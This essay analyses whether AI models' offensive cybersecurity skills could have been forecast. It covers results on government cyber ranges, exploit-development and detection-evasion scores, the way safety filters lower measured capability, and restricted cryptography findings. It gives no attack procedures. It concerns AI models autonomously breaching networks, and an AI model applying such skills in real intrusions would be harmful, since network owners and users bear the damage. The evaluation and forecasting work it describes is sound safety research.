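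The two Astra models cannot be distinguished by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded more quickly and cheaply. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

### Could anyone have foreseen the jump?

The result on the previous range, The Last Ones, was misleading. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the whole attack there, the best result in AISI's comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It would have been reasonable to expect at least an occasional success on a harder network.

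The two ranges probably require different skills. The Last Ones has a route built into its network, and a capable model can follow it from one weakness to the next. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had seen no such behaviour on its earlier ranges, so even a perfect score on those would not have shown whether a model could do original research.

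Short tests gave only a faint warning. Irregular also gave both models sets of individual challenges.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Improving from 85% to 100% on each step would raise the chance of finishing ten independent steps from about 20% to 100%. The network in Zero Energy had no active defenders, so the models had less need to avoid detection, the skill that hardly improved (last row). The jump could be much smaller on a network with active defenders.

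A general index could not have predicted the date of the jump, because nobody knew how difficult Zero Energy was on the index's scale. At the average rate of progress, a jump like this would take about eight months on a curve as steep as the OTIS mathematics test's, but this one took less. An evaluator could have predicted that the next model would be better at security, but not that it would go from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt.

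According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", even though it knew more than almost anyone about models' security skills. The useful warning came from tests of Astra itself. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, but before Astra's release it could not rule out the Critical level for that model.

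### Did Mythos Preview's skills come from general ability?

Claude Mythos Preview had caused similar surprise in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strong in general but "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In the same paper, Anthropic attributes these abilities to better understanding of code and better reasoning, not to training aimed at security.

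The model's other results fit this account. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the new model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5, from a different company, soon reached a similar level in security. According to The Decoder, AISI increasingly sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently.

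But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and training "not aimed at security" may still include a lot of relevant practice. A model that learns to find and repair faults in software also learns much of what it needs to find faults an attacker could use. Anthropic's account is therefore compatible with both of Epoch AI's worlds. Better reasoning may have improved everything, including security (the deep world), or training in software repair may have happened to teach skills that attackers also use (the contingent world).

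The account also explains the gain only after the fact, because an evaluator who accepted it in advance would still have needed to know how much a given improvement in coding would improve security skill. Average rates of progress were a fair guide to this. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's results imply 4.2 months for software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend, but adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

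This may mean that the model improved more in security than in software, but the evidence is weak. One extra model, however unusual, rarely changes a fitted trend by much. AISI's own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single earlier model.

The improvement was also uneven within security. Epoch AI collected about fifteen security benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development, the skill of turning a known weakness into a working attack. Finding the weakness is a separate skill, and an attacker needs both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also call the model's exploit development a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most concerned that the model could combine separate successes into a complete attack. An evaluator who tested only whether models could find weaknesses might have missed the most important change.

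Progress then slowed, at least on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on skills such as exploit development, though far above Claude Opus 4.8. A forecaster who relied on that small gain would have underestimated the next large gain, which came from OpenAI.

### Similar general scores, different security scores

If security skill is a by-product of general ability, models with similar general scores should do about equally well at security. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this indirectly when it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found the model similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself so that the answers could not have leaked.

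| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Similar model | Release of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| Short security puzzles (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 |

GLM-5.2 was therefore better at security puzzles than its general level or its software engineering would suggest, but its network result was about as good as its general level would suggest. An evaluator would have predicted its network result more accurately from its general capability than from its puzzle results. The differences amount to only a few months of progress and concern one model, so they might not recur.

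GPT-6 Astra is a clearer exception, because neither its general score nor its coding score would have led us to expect its lead in offensive security. Its general index was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and its software index was three points lower. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, notes that the model outperformed the other models compared in offensive security, though it came last among them on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents.

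Safeguards may explain part of this lead. Anthropic says that Fable 5, whose filters pass security requests to Opus 4.8, performs about as well as that weaker model on security tests. Fable 5's security score would therefore underestimate what the model could do without filters. A forecast from its general score would be too high for the security help an ordinary user could get from it.

The choice of test matters just as much. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack. In July, the British and American institutes used it to compare Moonshot's Kimi K3 with other models (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Leaked answers could not easily explain the whole gap, because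 a model with a true score of 39% could reach 100% only if it had memorised the answer to every problem it could not solve. The newer problems are probably also harder.

A fairer test of the general index would be to run Zero Energy on a Claude model that has no filters and the same index score as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the Claude model also succeeded every time, that would support predicting security skill from general capability. If it failed every time, as Sol did, the index would have missed whatever explains the difference between the Claude model and Astra. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

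### Programmers, mathematicians and attackers

In people, skill at programming or mathematics is a useful but limited sign of skill at security. Mental skills tend to correlate, so we expect a good mathematician to learn security faster than most people. But security also requires knowing how companies build and defend their networks, which most mathematicians never learn.

AISI's puzzle levels reflect this, since they are based on years of security experience rather than programming ability. A data analyst with a technical background but little security experience should manage the lowest level. The next level suits someone with one to three years of security experience, the one after that requires three to ten years, and the expert level requires more than ten.

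Models moved up these levels much faster than people do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models began completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level ones in 2025. If AISI is right that security skill increasingly comes with general progress, models needed far less separate practice than people do. Someone who predicted their progress from human careers would have expected them to fail expert puzzles for years.

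The same comparison also leads to overestimates. A person with ten years in security has usually worked on whole networks, so we assume that anyone who can solve expert puzzles can also carry out a long attack. But models acquired the two skills separately. They first solved expert puzzles in April 2025 or later, and about a year passed before one completed The Last Ones.

### Cryptography

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent a message. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare the difficulty of this work with that of mathematical benchmark problems.

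Mythos Preview's olympiad result came months earlier, and GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks. These scores were a general warning that models might contribute to mathematical research, including research on codes and ciphers. The Astra models' work in Zero Energy was another sign, because it drew partly on cryptography.

A benchmark score could not show that a model would find weaknesses in a widely used cipher. Every problem in a mathematical benchmark has an answer that its authors know, and a security puzzle has a flaw that its designers put there. But the cipher might have no practical weakness for even a brilliant model to find, and nobody knows in advance how strong it is.

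Cryptographers trust many ciphers largely because skilled people have tried for years to break them and failed. Those failures are weaker evidence that a cipher would resist a model that can try far more approaches, or whose strengths differ from a mathematician's.
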